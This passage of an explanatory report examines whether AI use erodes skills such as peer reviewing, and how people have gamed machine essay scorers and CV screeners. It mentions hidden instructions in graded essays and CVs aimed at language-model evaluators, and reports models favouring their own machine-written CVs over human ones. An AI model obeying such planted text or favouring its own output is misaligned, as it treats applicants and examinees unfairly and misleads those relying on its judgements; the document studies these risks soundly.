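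*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people also give up more easily after using AI. In three experiments, people recruited online worked through a series of problems. Some had an AI assistant that had been given the solutions, but they lost access to it without warning before the last three problems. The table shows how both groups did on those three.

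| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, AI group | Solved, control group | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. It excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with AI could pass this test by copying its answers. The second experiment fixed the flaw by testing everyone without AI at the start. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance.

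Liu and colleagues propose that instant answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, so that unaided work feels harder than before. This is plausible, but participants' pay didn't depend on their answers, so they had little reason to persist, and some may just have been annoyed to lose the assistant. The experiments lasted about 15 minutes and tested people immediately, so they show a short-term effect on effort and performance, but not that months of AI use make people less persistent.

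In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints or clarifications. The two groups had done about equally well on the pretest, so weaker fraction skills are less likely to explain the gap, but the answer-seekers may have been less interested in the task.

The longer-term evidence is observational and comes from schools. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, followed 26,811 Chinese secondary pupils for 30 months and compared how their results changed as they took up AI at different times. They estimate that AI raised homework scores by 18% and cut homework time by 30%, but lowered scores in monthly closed-book exams by 20% within six months. The full effect on entrance exams took about two years to appear. If pupils tended to turn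 to AI when they were losing interest in school, some of the decline would have happened anyway.

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing kinds of maths problem rather than users with non-users. According to Fan's summary, its data cover 3.2 million interactions on a learning platform. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on problems that AI could easily solve. They then did worse on those problems in supervised tests of what they remembered, but better without supervision. Copying from a chatbot would explain the better unsupervised results, which a general loss of interest in maths would not.

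### When AI improves later unaided work

Not every experiment finds harm. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Some could use any AI tool, such as ChatGPT, while a control group had only ordinary sources such as Google and Wikipedia. On a test immediately afterwards, with no aids allowed, the control group answered 56.3% of questions correctly and the AI group scored 7.2 percentage points higher. Some of the AI group broke the rules during this test, which the researchers estimate accounts for about a fifth of the gain. A week later, when nobody broke the rules, the AI group was 3.9 points ahead, although chance could explain that difference (p = 0.068).

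The result may differ partly because students with AI spent as much time learning, on average, as those without it. The Chinese pupils finished their homework sooner with AI, whereas these students saved time on writing but spent some of it reading and searching. Most of those who used AI also worked with it, mainly by asking it to explain concepts. Only 9% of users just had it do the work, and their essays a week later were no better than the control group's. Contractor and Reyes also combined 14 other studies and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations, with a 95% interval of 0.08 to 0.29. Many of those studies used specially designed tutors, so the average is weak evidence about ordinary chatbots.

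Purpose-built AI tutors can do well. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial by Google and the education company Eedi with 165 British pupils. Those tutored by an AI whose messages a human expert checked solved 66.2% of new problems on later topics, compared with 60.7% for pupils with human tutors alone. *StudentBench* (2026) found that AI tutoring, with no expert checking the messages, produced the same gains as human tutoring on the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate courses.

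There is less evidence of gains among working professionals. Contractor and Reyes cite a trial in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. The trial's registration, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, describes a plan to combine the tool with training in how to use it, so some of the improvement may have come from the training. If the difference between senior and junior lawyers is real, it fits the finding from dermatology that experts are better able to check an AI's explanation against what they already know.

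Fan explains the mixed results by proposing that people keep or gain skill when they do the thinking themselves and lose out when the AI does it for them. One trial Fan describes fits this well: 968 participants practised empathic communication while an AI assessed and guided their attempts, and they improved by 0.98 standard deviations, a large effect. But Fan stresses that the explanation is unproven. Researchers can randomly assign people to a tool that gives hints or one that gives answers, but they can't assign how hard someone thinks while using it.

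### What if the tool is always there?

Losing a skill isn't always a problem. Many people who own a calculator have forgotten long division and are no worse off. Similarly, if AI does part of a job better than people do and is always available, keeping up the old skill wastes time they could spend on something else. But those two conditions are hard to meet.

The tool has to be available often enough for its benefits to outweigh the harm when it is off. The colonoscopy figures allow a rough calculation, if one assumes that the whole Polish drop was a real loss of skill. Let *p* be the share of examinations with AI. Doctors break even when the average detection rate is back at 28.4%:

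p × (rate with AI) + (1 − p) × 22.4% = 28.4%

Budzyń and colleagues cite an average gain of 8.1 percentage points from AI across 20 randomised trials. Adding this to the original detection rate of 28.4% gives a rate of 36.5% with AI, and doctors would have to use AI in at least 43% of examinations to find as many adenomas as before. But if the doctors in those trials had already lost skill, the gain should be added to 22.4%, the later rate without AI. The rate with AI is then 30.5%, and doctors would have to use it in at least 74% of examinations. The Polish centres actually achieved 25.3% with AI, and at that rate doctors would find fewer adenomas than before even if they always used it.

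Pilots nearly always have autopilot available, and Bastani and colleagues recount that over-reliance on it led the US Federal Aviation Administration to recommend that pilots use it less, so that they could still fly safely when it failed. The regulator evidently thought that regular practice would preserve manual flying skill, but its advice was a precaution and does not establish which parts of the skill fade first or how much practice restores them. An uneventful flight by hand presumably exercises a pilot's control of the aircraft more than their ability to recognise a faulty instrument, so what pilots practise probably matters too.

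The tool alone must also do as well as a skilled person using it, not just better than an unaided person, because that combination is lost when the skill is. A chatbot may find more flaws than a reviewer and still miss some that the two would have found together. Even then, letting the skill go could be worthwhile if finding those extra flaws takes a lot of expert time.

The calculator comparison doesn't hold when people need the skill to check the tool. People rarely check a calculator, because it is practically never wrong. Language models make mistakes that are hard to predict, and Shen and Tamkin's programmers fell furthest behind in debugging, the skill they would need to notice such mistakes. Losing the skill matters less when a computer can check the work, as it can with a formal proof.

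Finally, other skills may depend on the one that is lost. Liu and colleagues argue that even fractions, which any calculator can handle, are a foundation for algebra. An engineer who has forgotten some arithmetic still understands algebra, but a child who never learned fractions may not learn it. The argument is much weaker for people who are still learning than for experts. Even for experts, it applies to some tasks better than others. A reviewer can safely forget how to format references, but still needs to know how to spot overlapping training and test images, because current models miss many flaws of that kind.

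## What reviewing skill is there to lose, and is it being lost?

In controlled trials summarised in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), reviewers found only a quarter to a third of the errors or weaknesses that researchers had planted in a manuscript. Many reviewers therefore never showed some of the skill that people fear losing to AI. There is still something to lose, because several weak reviewers together catch a fair number of errors, and because beginners have to learn to judge papers. The claim that AI is already eroding reviewers' skill is an inference from other fields.

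### The parts of a review

A reviewer of the flood paper first has to work out what the researchers did and how the 94% supports their claim. The reviewer also looks for errors such as the overlapping images, compares the paper with earlier work and judges how much the result matters. Then they have to write criticism the authors can use, such as a request for a new test on rivers that were not in the network's training data.

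The ICML 2026 survey by Kim and colleagues shows which of these tasks reviewers use a language model to help with. Some of its percentages cover all reviewers who used a model ("users"), and others cover reviewers under the permissive policy, over 90% of whom were users.

| Part of reviewing | What reviewers used a model for | Share | Of whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing the argument | Understanding the paper | 66.5% | Users |
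| Finding errors | Checking technical correctness | 40.7% | Permissive policy |
| Placing the work in its literature | Reviewing related work | 37.5% | Users |
| Weighing the paper | Identifying strengths or weaknesses | 14.8% | Permissive policy |
| Writing usable criticism | Polishing their own text | 73.8% | Users |
| Writing usable criticism | Expanding notes into full text | 22.8% | Permissive policy |

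The survey had no separate option for judging importance, and the closest option was strengths and weaknesses. The permissive policy prohibited using AI for this, and some reviewers may have done so without admitting it.

Polishing a review is the most common use and probably the least harmful, since the reviewer has already decided what to say. Using AI to understand the paper could do more harm, although ICML allowed it. A reviewer who reads in a chatbot's summary that the network "was tested on new images" has little reason to ask when and where those images were taken. But the survey's example of this use was clarifying concepts or background. A reviewer who looks up an unfamiliar term and then follows the argument without help may learn something.

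### How many errors do reviewers find?

In the 1990s, the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, sent its reviewers a paper containing eight deliberate errors. The 221 who returned a report commented on an average of two. A few found four or five, and many found none. Hiding the authors' names or asking reviewers to sign their reports made no difference.

*What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports a larger trial with 607 *BMJ* reviewers. Each reviewer received three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. They were best at noticing biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. Even so, fewer than 40% of the reviewers who did not recommend rejection mentioned it.

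These counts may understate what reviewers noticed, because someone who has found a fatal flaw has little reason to list eight more. But reviewers who recommended rejection found more errors than those who didn't, so this cannot be the main reason the counts are low. The problem also seems to extend beyond artificial errors. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomised trials.

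Computer science reviewers may be no better. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment at a major machine learning conference in which only one of 79 reviews identified an inserted flaw. They also cite a finding that reviewers' confidence and self-reported expertise did not correlate with the quality of their reviews. The 79 reviews are weak evidence about reviewers in general, since the flaw may have been unusually hard to see.

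AI systems have scored higher on tests of this kind. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71. The worst caught 30, about the same share as an average *BMJ* reviewer. However, the papers and errors were different from those given to the *BMJ* reviewers, and Litvak did not count false alarms, so this is not evidence that the systems are better reviewers. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. A human reviewer who knows what such a paper should report may therefore still catch errors that the systems miss.

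Weak individual reviewers can also be useful as a group. If three reviewers each have a 30% chance of noticing an error, and their chances are independent, the chance that at least one of them notices it is:

1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%

If AI use lowered each reviewer's chance of catching an error to 20%, the chance that at least one of three reviewers catches it would fall to 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. Real groups do worse because some errors are hard for everyone to see. Even so, a modest loss of skill in each reviewer could let many more errors through.

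The few reviewers who used to find four or five errors out of eight have the most skill to lose. If a reviewer would have missed the overlapping images in 2019, missing them now is not evidence that chatbots have eroded their skill, and a chatbot might even help them find the overlap. Planted errors also test only one part of reviewing. Someone who misses most of them may still know that another group published the same result last year.

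### Does practice make better reviewers?

If practice built the skill, experienced reviewers should write better reviews. Callaham and Tercier (2007), in *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers*, tested this by comparing editors' 1-to-5 ratings of 2,856 reviews at *Annals of Emergency Medicine* with the backgrounds of the 306 reviewers. Academic rank and formal training in critical appraisal did not predict better reviews, and reviewers less than ten years out of training did slightly better than their seniors. All the factors together distinguished acceptable from unacceptable reviews barely better than guessing (an AUC of 0.52).

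Part of the reason may be that the journal stops using people whose reviews regularly score 1 or 2. Editors gave 68% of the reviews a 4 or a 5, so there were few poor reviewers whose experience could be compared with that of good ones. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether people learn from their first few reviews.

Callaham and Charles McCulloch later followed reviewers at the same journal for 14 years, through almost 15,000 reviews. According to Times Higher Education's *Time and experience are no friends of peer review*, 92% of the reviewers got worse, even after the researchers allowed for differences in how editors marked. *Peer Review*, an article of advice for reviewers, lists cognitive changes, competing priorities and rising expectations as proposed reasons. If editors simply came to expect more, the reviews themselves may not have declined. The ratings fell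 long before chatbots existed, so researchers who tracked reviewers only from 2022 onwards could find a similar decline and wrongly blame AI.

Short training has done little to help. In Schroter's trial, *BMJ* reviewers who attended a workshop or worked through a self-taught package found more major errors than the control group soon afterwards. According to ASAPbio, an organisation that promotes open peer review, the benefit was no longer apparent six months later. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled four trials of training, feedback and mentoring with 616 reviewers and found no effect on the quality of reports, though the results varied widely. Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, concluded from ten studies that training may slightly improve error detection.

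Pairing new reviewers with a senior mentor gives them longer contact with an expert, but Rohmann, Wülk and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of the researcher-led "Peerspectives" peer review training course on review quality*, count it among the methods that have shown limited value. Houry, Green and Callaham (2012), in *Does mentoring new peer reviewers improve review quality?*, randomly gave some new reviewers a senior mentor and asked them to discuss each of their first three reviews with the mentor by email or phone.

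Rohmann and colleagues tested something more intensive, a course of about 18 weeks for doctoral students in Berlin. After 12 hours of lectures, small groups spent another 12 hours with an experienced editor, reviewing manuscripts that the *BMJ* was considering. Each student also reviewed one manuscript alone before the course and another after it. *BMJ* editors, who did not know which reviews came from before the course, gave the earlier ones an average of 3.47 out of 5 and the later ones 3.83. Of 78 students, 46 scored higher after the course and 14 scored lower.

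The study had no control group or later follow-up, so the gain may have had other causes or may have faded, as it did in Schroter's trial. Still, it suggests that people can learn to review when they get a lot of practice and an expert goes through the work with them. The *BMJ*'s own reviewers still did better, as 30% of their reports earned the top mark compared with 6% of the students'. This gap shows that some people review much better than a trained beginner, but not that experience made them good, because the journal probably invites back people who have done well before.

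### Learning on the job

Few reviewers take a course like that. McDowell, Knutsen and colleagues (2019), in *Co-reviewing and ghostwriting by early-career researchers in the peer review of manuscripts*, asked 498 researchers, mostly junior life scientists, how they had learned to review. They most often cited the reviews of their own papers, followed by learning from a supervisor. About 73% had contributed to a review that a journal had requested from someone else, usually their supervisor.

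At its best, this co-reviewing is an apprenticeship. The student drafts a report, the supervisor corrects it, and both later read the other reviews and the editor's decision, so the student can compare their judgement with several others. But 52% of those who answered a question about editing had, at least once, not edited a report with their supervisor. Many had written a full report and had no further involvement after handing it over. Reviewing without being corrected may be one reason why experience seems to help reviewers so little.

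AI could weaken this apprenticeship if the student asks a chatbot to draft the report, or if the supervisor asks a chatbot instead of the student, who then never sees the paper. The reviews that students receive on their own work are changing too, since AI wrote roughly a fifth of the reviews at ICLR 2026. A student whose first reviews are long lists of minor requests may conclude that all reviews should look like that.

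Early-career researchers are the most at risk because they have the least reviewing skill to fall back on, and they may never acquire it if they rely on a model from the start. Of the 1,414 people in the ICML survey who answered a question about their doctorate, 35.8% did not have one, and another 18.2% had received theirs since 2024. More than half therefore did at least part of their research training after ChatGPT became available.

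Losing reviewing skill could affect research as well as peer review. Reviewers who learn to ask where another team's test images came from are more likely to ask the same about their own, and people see faults more easily in work they have no stake in. *The present and future of peer review* (Aczel et al., 2025) lists learning how to evaluate research among junior scientists' reasons for reviewing. Respondents to the ICML survey also mentioned learning the background of a subfield.

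There is weak evidence that reviewing helps people with their own papers. After the Berlin course, students' confidence in their own scientific writing rose from 3.3 to 3.8 on a five-point scale. Their confidence in reviewing rose much more, from 2.5 to 3.9, while editors saw a more modest improvement in the reviews. Greater confidence doesn't show that the students' writing improved. If reviewing does help, the main harm to a student who delegates reviews to AI might be to the quality of their own research.

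### Could AI teach reviewing?

Baumann and colleagues argue that people's ability to evaluate research becomes more important as AI produces more of it, and that automating peer review risks automating the skills scientists will need most. This argument assumes that ordinary reviewing builds skill. Callaham's studies give some reason to doubt that, at least for established reviewers who get little feedback. The argument is more convincing for beginners, who need to work through papers before anyone can correct their judgement. The Berlin course depended on such practice, because students had to identify possible criticisms alone before discussing them with the group.

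AI might also provide the feedback that reviewers lack. Chen and colleagues point out that reviewers get little formal training and that few venues give them structured comments on their reviews. In the ICLR 2025 experiment, a model emailed reviewers comments of this kind. Bruno, a radiologist, adds that AI can alert reviewers to literature they did not know.

ReviewFlow, a tool for novice reviewers, guides them through the criteria for a review, recommends citations and turns their notes into an outline. Chen and colleagues report that it improved the structure and coverage of reviews, but that users still struggled to turn its prompts into substantive criticism. That takes judgement, which is what beginners most need to develop, and the tool seems to have helped with it least.

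A reviewer who adds a missing reason after an email prompt may later give reasons unprompted, or may still need the prompt. Whether AI teaches the skill or replaces it probably depends on when the reviewer uses it. Reviewers still practise the skill if AI comments only on a finished draft, but they lose much of that practice if it supplies the criticisms first. The Turkish maths trial found a similar difference between a tutor that gave hints and a chatbot that gave answers.

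### A test of deskilling

The argument that AI deskills reviewers relies on evidence from colonoscopies, maths exams and programming quizzes. Reviewing differs from all three. A doctor may perform several colonoscopies in a day, while a reviewer may judge only a few papers in a year. Reviewers therefore have weaker habits to begin with, and more time between reviews to forget what they know.

A direct test would combine planted errors with random assignment. Reviewers would first assess a paper with known errors, without AI and under supervision, because some ICML reviewers used a model despite the ban. For the next three or four review cycles, one group would work without AI, another would see an AI review before reading each paper, and a third would get AI comments only after drafting their own review. Everyone would then review a new paper with planted errors, again without AI. The researchers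 would vary which paper came first, as Rohmann's team did, so that a harder paper would not be mistaken for a loss of skill.

If K₀ and K₁ are the average numbers of errors a group finds before and after, the effect of AI on unaided skill is:

effect = (K₁ − K₀ with AI) − (K₁ − K₀ without AI)

Suppose the group that sees AI reviews first goes from finding 2.6 errors to finding 2.2, while the group without AI goes from 2.6 to 2.5. The effect of AI is −0.3 errors, because 0.1 of the 0.4 drop would have happened anyway. A second unaided test a few weeks later could show whether reviewers had lost the skill or only stopped paying attention, which the Polish colonoscopy study could not determine.

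Reviewers should also assess some unaltered papers. Otherwise, a person who objects to everything would look skilled. This is a concern because the training in Schroter's trial made reviewers more likely to recommend rejection. The researchers would need to analyse beginners separately, since the question for beginners is whether they improve more slowly with AI than without it.

The main obstacle is size. A common rule of thumb for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups is:

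people per group ≈ 16 × (standard deviation / difference)²

If the number of errors found has a standard deviation of about 2, which is a guess, detecting a difference of half an error would take 16 × (2 / 0.5)², or about 256 people per group. Some would drop out over several cycles, so the study would have to start with more. That is a lot of reviewers for one journal, though the *BMJ* managed 607 in total, and a conference as large as ICML has plenty.

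NeurIPS already has part of the design, since its 2026 experiment randomly assigns volunteers to review with or without a model. It could keep them in the same groups for several years and test how well they review without a model. *Problems with Peer Review Shine a Light on Gaps in Scientific Training* proposes calibrating reviewers on test manuscripts to measure how well they find faults in methods and analysis. A conference that did this every year would also have a record of whether its reviewers were getting better or worse.

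## What happened when essays and job applications were scored by machine?

If reviewers rely on AI, authors have a reason to tailor their papers to it. Testing companies and employers faced the same problem earlier, when they began using software to judge people who had much to gain by fooling it. Experts have repeatedly fooled essay-scoring programs, in one case with complete nonsense. Current language models are harder to fool with crude tricks, although some have strongly favored CVs written by a model. Much less is known about how many ordinary examinees and job applicants game these systems.

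### Why a predictable scorer invites gaming

Children from homes with many books tend to do better at school. A school could use this fact to choose its pupils, but parents who found out could buy books nobody reads. In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) use this example to illustrate Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop measuring well once it is used as a target. The number of books is a proxy, something easy to count that usually goes with what the school wants. It stops being useful once parents can easily change it without changing how well their children learn.

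Hardt and colleagues model such situations as a game between a "Jury" and a "Contestant". The Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting applications. The Contestant sees the rule and can alter their application, at a cost, before the Jury applies it. If *x* is the original application, Δ(*x*) the altered one, *f* the Jury's decision (+1 for acceptance, −1 for rejection) and *c* the cost of the change, the Contestant tries to maximise:

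f(Δ(x)) − c(x, Δ(x))

Acceptance rather than rejection is worth 2 to the Contestant, who therefore makes a change only if it secures acceptance and costs less than 2. The Jury aims to give each altered application the decision the original deserved. The model therefore treats every change as worthless in itself. That is reasonable for unread books, but an author who fixes a confusing proof because a chatbot flagged it has improved the paper.

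An exam with a pass mark shows how gaming affects a whole group. Suppose 1,000 pupils write an essay, and their machine scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and perfectly reflect their ability. With a pass mark of 70, 300 pupils pass. Then a coaching school discovers that a certain memorised paragraph adds 10 points to any essay. Passing is well worth the evening it takes to learn. Pupils who would have scored between 60 and 70 can now pass, bringing the total to 400. But the college has only 300 places, so it raises the pass mark.

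| Who uses the paragraph | Pass mark | Pupils who pass | Undeserved passes | Undeserved fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 70 | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone | 70 | 400 | 100 | 0 |
| Everyone | 80 | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| Half the pupils at every level | 75 | 300 | 25 | 25 |

If everyone uses the paragraph and the pass mark rises to 80, the same 300 pupils pass as at the start, but those whose honest score is between 70 and 80 now have to learn a useless paragraph to pass. If only half the pupils know the trick, a pass mark of 75 keeps the number of passes at 300, but 25 of those who pass take places from better writers who didn't use it.

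A Jury that anticipates this can set the mark at 80 from the start. Hardt and colleagues show how to find a nearly optimal rule when costs have a simple structure, such as the price of extra books. In a test on spam from a Brazilian social network, their method beat a standard classifier even when they had misjudged how much gaming there would be. For more complicated costs, they prove that even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so an efficient method probably doesn't exist. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) gives a similarly pessimistic result for rules that are only locally optimal.

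Examiners may not know which tricks people use or how many points each one adds. Raising the pass mark also won't correct the ranking if a trick helps some essays more than others. Keeping the scoring rule secret gives limited protection, because details leak and outsiders can work out a lot from past decisions. A reviewer's chatbot is hardly secret, since authors can use the same one.

### Fooling e-rater

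Ellis Page, who developed automated essay scoring in the 1960s, openly acknowledged that it relied on proxies. A computer could not assess whether a student had chosen an apt word, but it could count how many words were not on a list of common ones. E-rater, a program from the testing organisation ETS, worked in much the same way. Perelman (2020) explains in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* that the program scored vocabulary by the length and rarity of words, and organisation and development by the number and length of paragraphs. Its developers weighted such features so that the total matched human scores as closely as possible. Barkaoui and Woodworth cite a finding that content accounted for only 1% to 6% of the variation in scores from Criterion, a classroom system based on e-rater.

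ETS tested the weaknesses of its own scoring program, e-rater. For *Stumping E-Rater* (2001), Powers, Burstein and colleagues invited specialists in writing, linguistics, language testing and software to write essays that the program would score higher or lower than they deserved. *Machine Scoring Fails the Test*, a critical statement from NCTE, a US association of English teachers, reports that human readers came within one point of each other on 92% of the essays, but e-rater came within one point of the readers on only 65%. The specialists were trying to fool the program, so the 65% doesn't measure its accuracy on ordinary essays.

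The specialists found it easier to raise e-rater's scores than to lower them. E-rater gave its top score of 6 to some essays that repeated whole paragraphs, and to some that borrowed key phrases from the question but agreed with it instead of analysing it. Human readers gave these essays very low scores. E-rater also scored essays with subtle transitions or frequent literary allusions too low. The study warned against using e-rater as the only scorer. According to a 2014 chapter by Powers, Burstein and colleagues, also called *Stumping e-rater*, ETS later added flags for repetition that send such essays straight to human readers.

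Perelman, a former director of university writing programmes, showed in 2014 that meaningless essays could get high scores from a machine. He and three undergraduates took four weeks to build the BABEL Generator, which turns one to three keywords into nonsense full of long, rare words. One of its essays includes the sentence "Educatee on an assassination will always be a part of mankind." Perelman submitted 38 essays to ETS's paid practice site for the GRE. All scored at least 4 out of 6, and 16 scored 6. Of those 16, 14 were between 950 and 999 words long, because Perelman had combined pairs of shorter essays to exploit the higher scores that the scoring program, e-rater, gave to longer essays.

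ETS researchers confirmed the weakness on a much larger scale in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2018). They generated 106,239 BABEL essays, and e-rater gave most of them a 4 or a 5. A newer version gave somewhat lower scores, but they were still much too high. They then trained a detector, which separated nonsense from genuine essays without error in a test set of 41,260. Among more than 430,000 essays from real exams, it flagged fewer than 100. Human readers had given all but one of these the lowest score or judged them impossible to score.

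Perelman replied that the detector solves a problem that does not exist, since nobody can run the generator during an exam. Cahill and colleagues also think examinees are unlikely to write anything like a BABEL essay. A more realistic tactic is to memorise some impressive words, and e-rater held up better against this. Cahill and colleagues cite an experiment in which Bejar and colleagues replaced up to 5% of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms. Between 80% and 90% of the scores stayed the same. Perelman objects that 5% is only ten words in a 200-word essay, and that a determined student could learn more.

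The real GRE had a safeguard that the practice site lacked. Under the rules Perelman quotes, at least one person read every essay. If the human score and e-rater's score were close, the candidate received their average. If not, a second person read the essay and the two human scores decided the result. This rule can stop crude gaming, because nonsense that got a 6 from e-rater and a 1 from a reader would gain nothing. But it only halves the benefit of subtle gaming. If a reader gave a padded essay a 3, e-rater gave it a 4 and ETS counted those scores as close, the essay would get 3.5.

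### Are language models harder to fool?

How easily a machine scorer can be fooled depends on the model and on how developers use it. Ravindran and Choi (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness in LLM based Automated Essay Scoring*, trained DeBERTa, a fairly small language model, on about 15,500 school essays that people had scored from 1 to 6. Its scores for new essays agreed closely with human ones, but pasting in a second copy of an essay raised its score by an average of 0.93 points, and two extra copies raised it by 1.28. Repetition had also raised scores from e-rater, an older essay-scoring program, in 2001.

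Two other tricks, adding a paragraph of grand but empty sentences and adding ten words typical of good essays, each slightly lowered the average score. Shuffling an essay's passages made almost no difference, so the order of the argument seems to have mattered very little. Adding a second copy of the essay raised the score by about one point for essays that people had scored 3 or 4, but by only 0.27 for those scored 6. If everyone repeated their essays, the excellent ones would stand out less, and raising the pass mark would not fix that.

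Repetition lowered scores on a newer system built on GPT-5 models. Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, tested it on 545 short answers about how to handle difficult situations, such as a quarrel between two friends leading a group project. The language model identifies relevant features in an answer, and a statistical formula turns them into a score from 1 to 5. Repeating the whole answer lowered the average score from 3.11 to 2.82. Restating the scenario made answers 77% longer without changing the average. When the researchers paired answers with the wrong question, the average fell to 2.38 if the question tested the same skill and to 1.69 if it tested a different one.

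One trick that did work a little was adding a stock sentence about being respectful and non-judgemental, which raised the average score to 3.28. The scores also became less spread out, which suggests that weak answers gained the most. Walsh and Ivan tried only one such sentence, and they work for the company that runs the test, but their results are a clear improvement on e-rater's. The answers averaged 54 words, however, so the results may not hold for long essays, let alone research papers.

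A grader that scores honest answers accurately can still be gamed. *Enhancing Security and Strengthening Defenses in Automated Short-Answer Grading Systems* (2025) describes a grader with an F1 score of 0.98 out of 1 on real answers. Before its developers trained it to resist gaming, it accepted 6%, 19% and 44% of the artificial answers they produced with three different strategies. Language models can also follow instructions in the text they are grading, a weakness that e-rater lacked. *Evaluating Austrian A-Level German Essays with Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the models it tested can't yet grade these exams alone, and it names hidden instructions as a future risk.

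### CVs written for machines

Older screening software often searched CVs for keywords. Applicants could respond by copying terms from the job advertisement whether or not they had the skills, a practice called keyword stuffing. They could also hide the terms from recruiters by putting them in white text, which the software would still read. A language model that assesses whether someone's experience fits the job should be harder to fool with keywords, but applicants can now also hide commands to the model in the text.

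Applicants may also gain an advantage just by letting a model write for them. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 CVs that people had written before generative AI became widespread and had several language models write their own versions. When the models evaluated the CVs, most preferred their own versions to the human ones, even after the researchers controlled for quality. For the major models, this bias ranged from 67% to 82%, on a measure where 0 means no preference.

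The researchers then simulated hiring in 24 occupations. Applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist than equally qualified people who had written their own CVs. A 20% chance of being shortlisted, for example, would rise to about 25% to 32%. The advantage was largest in business fields such as accounting and sales.

Applicants may not need to know which model an employer uses. GPT-4o had a bias of over 80% against human-written CVs but did not consistently favour its own versions over those of other models, so its bias seems to be towards machine-written prose in general. DeepSeek-V3, however, strongly favoured its own CVs over those from a LLaMA model.

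These results come from simulations with models that are now old, and it is hard to rule out that the rewritten CVs were better. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that good writing also helps with human employers, citing a study in which algorithmic writing assistance improved CVs and increased hiring. The bias also seems partly fixable, since telling the models to ignore who had written a CV, or combining their votes with those of smaller models, reduced it by 17% to 63%.

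### How far do people adapt?

These experiments show which tricks would work, but not how many people use them. There seem to be no good figures on how many job applicants stuff their CVs with keywords, hide text in them or choose the same AI model as the employer.

Coaching may explain one measured gap between machine and human essay scores. Perelman cites a 2012 study by ETS researchers in which e-rater scored GRE essays from mainland China more than half a point higher, on average, than human readers did. The researchers suggested that coaching schools there had students memorise long passages. E-rater would give this polished text a high score, while a person might notice that it was slightly off topic. But Perelman also offers another explanation, that e-rater missed many errors in the use of "a" and "the". The gap is therefore weak evidence that students were writing for the program.

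Students also learned to write formulaic essays before machines scored them. Perelman quotes a 1983 account of placement essays at Brooklyn College, where human readers found a whole batch that used "however", "accordingly" and "therefore" in the same order, paragraph after paragraph. The students had evidently learned a formula for pleasing human readers.

Critics of machine scoring say that it distorts teaching. Perelman warns that teachers will have to drill students in rare words and inflated prose, and NCTE argues that they will neglect what matters most in writing. This is plausible, because teachers do adapt to tests, but neither measured a change in what teachers taught. NCTE complains that a 2003 book on automated scoring included no studies of its impact in real classrooms. Anecdotes are easier to find, such as one in FairTest's *Testing Computerized Writing Exams (expanded)* about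 a pupil in Virginia who got the top score for an essay that began by repeating one sentence. The pupil was checking whether the software worked, though, and wasn't gaming the test to pass it.

The best sign that many examinees adapt to machine scoring is that a testing company changed its exam. Pearson runs PTE Academic, an English test that Australia accepts for visas and that is scored mainly by AI. According to *the pte now has human raters*, a blog post by TOEFL Resources, people had previously rated only answers that the software flagged as anomalous. In August 2025, Pearson brought in human experts to help detect copied or unoriginal answers. Pearson's *PTE changes 2025* says that people now score content alongside the AI in seven of the 22 question types, and that a second person decides when the first and the AI disagree.

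Pearson seems to have mainly targeted templates, which are memorised answers that candidates adapt to the question. The blogger counted at least 37 uses of the term "templated responses" in Pearson's webinar. A company that sells automated scoring would be unlikely to pay for human raters if only a handful of candidates used templates. But this evidence is indirect, and it doesn't show how many candidates used them or how many points they gained.

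Pearson also developed software that scores answers from 0 (no sign of gaming) to 1 (strong evidence of it) and shows the scores to its human raters. The scores may help raters spot templates, but they could also anchor their judgement. TOEFL Resources' *more on templates and human raters* points out that the software learns from templates on the web and social media, so it may miss private ones that candidates buy from expensive coaches. As in the pass-mark example, people who know a trick that others don't would benefit most.

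### From examinees to authors

A conference that accepts about a quarter of its papers, however high the scores are, is like the college with 300 places. If AI reviewers give higher scores to a certain style, or to AI-written papers as AI screeners do to AI-written CVs, authors who ignore this will fall behind even when their science is just as good. Once everyone has adapted, scores will be higher, but the conference will accept the same number of papers.

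Peer reviewers are usually experts, who should catch anything as crude as a BABEL essay. But a rule like the GRE's works only if the human score is independent of the machine's. A reviewer who asks a chatbot for its opinion before forming their own may give a similarly inflated score, and the editor will see no disagreement to investigate.

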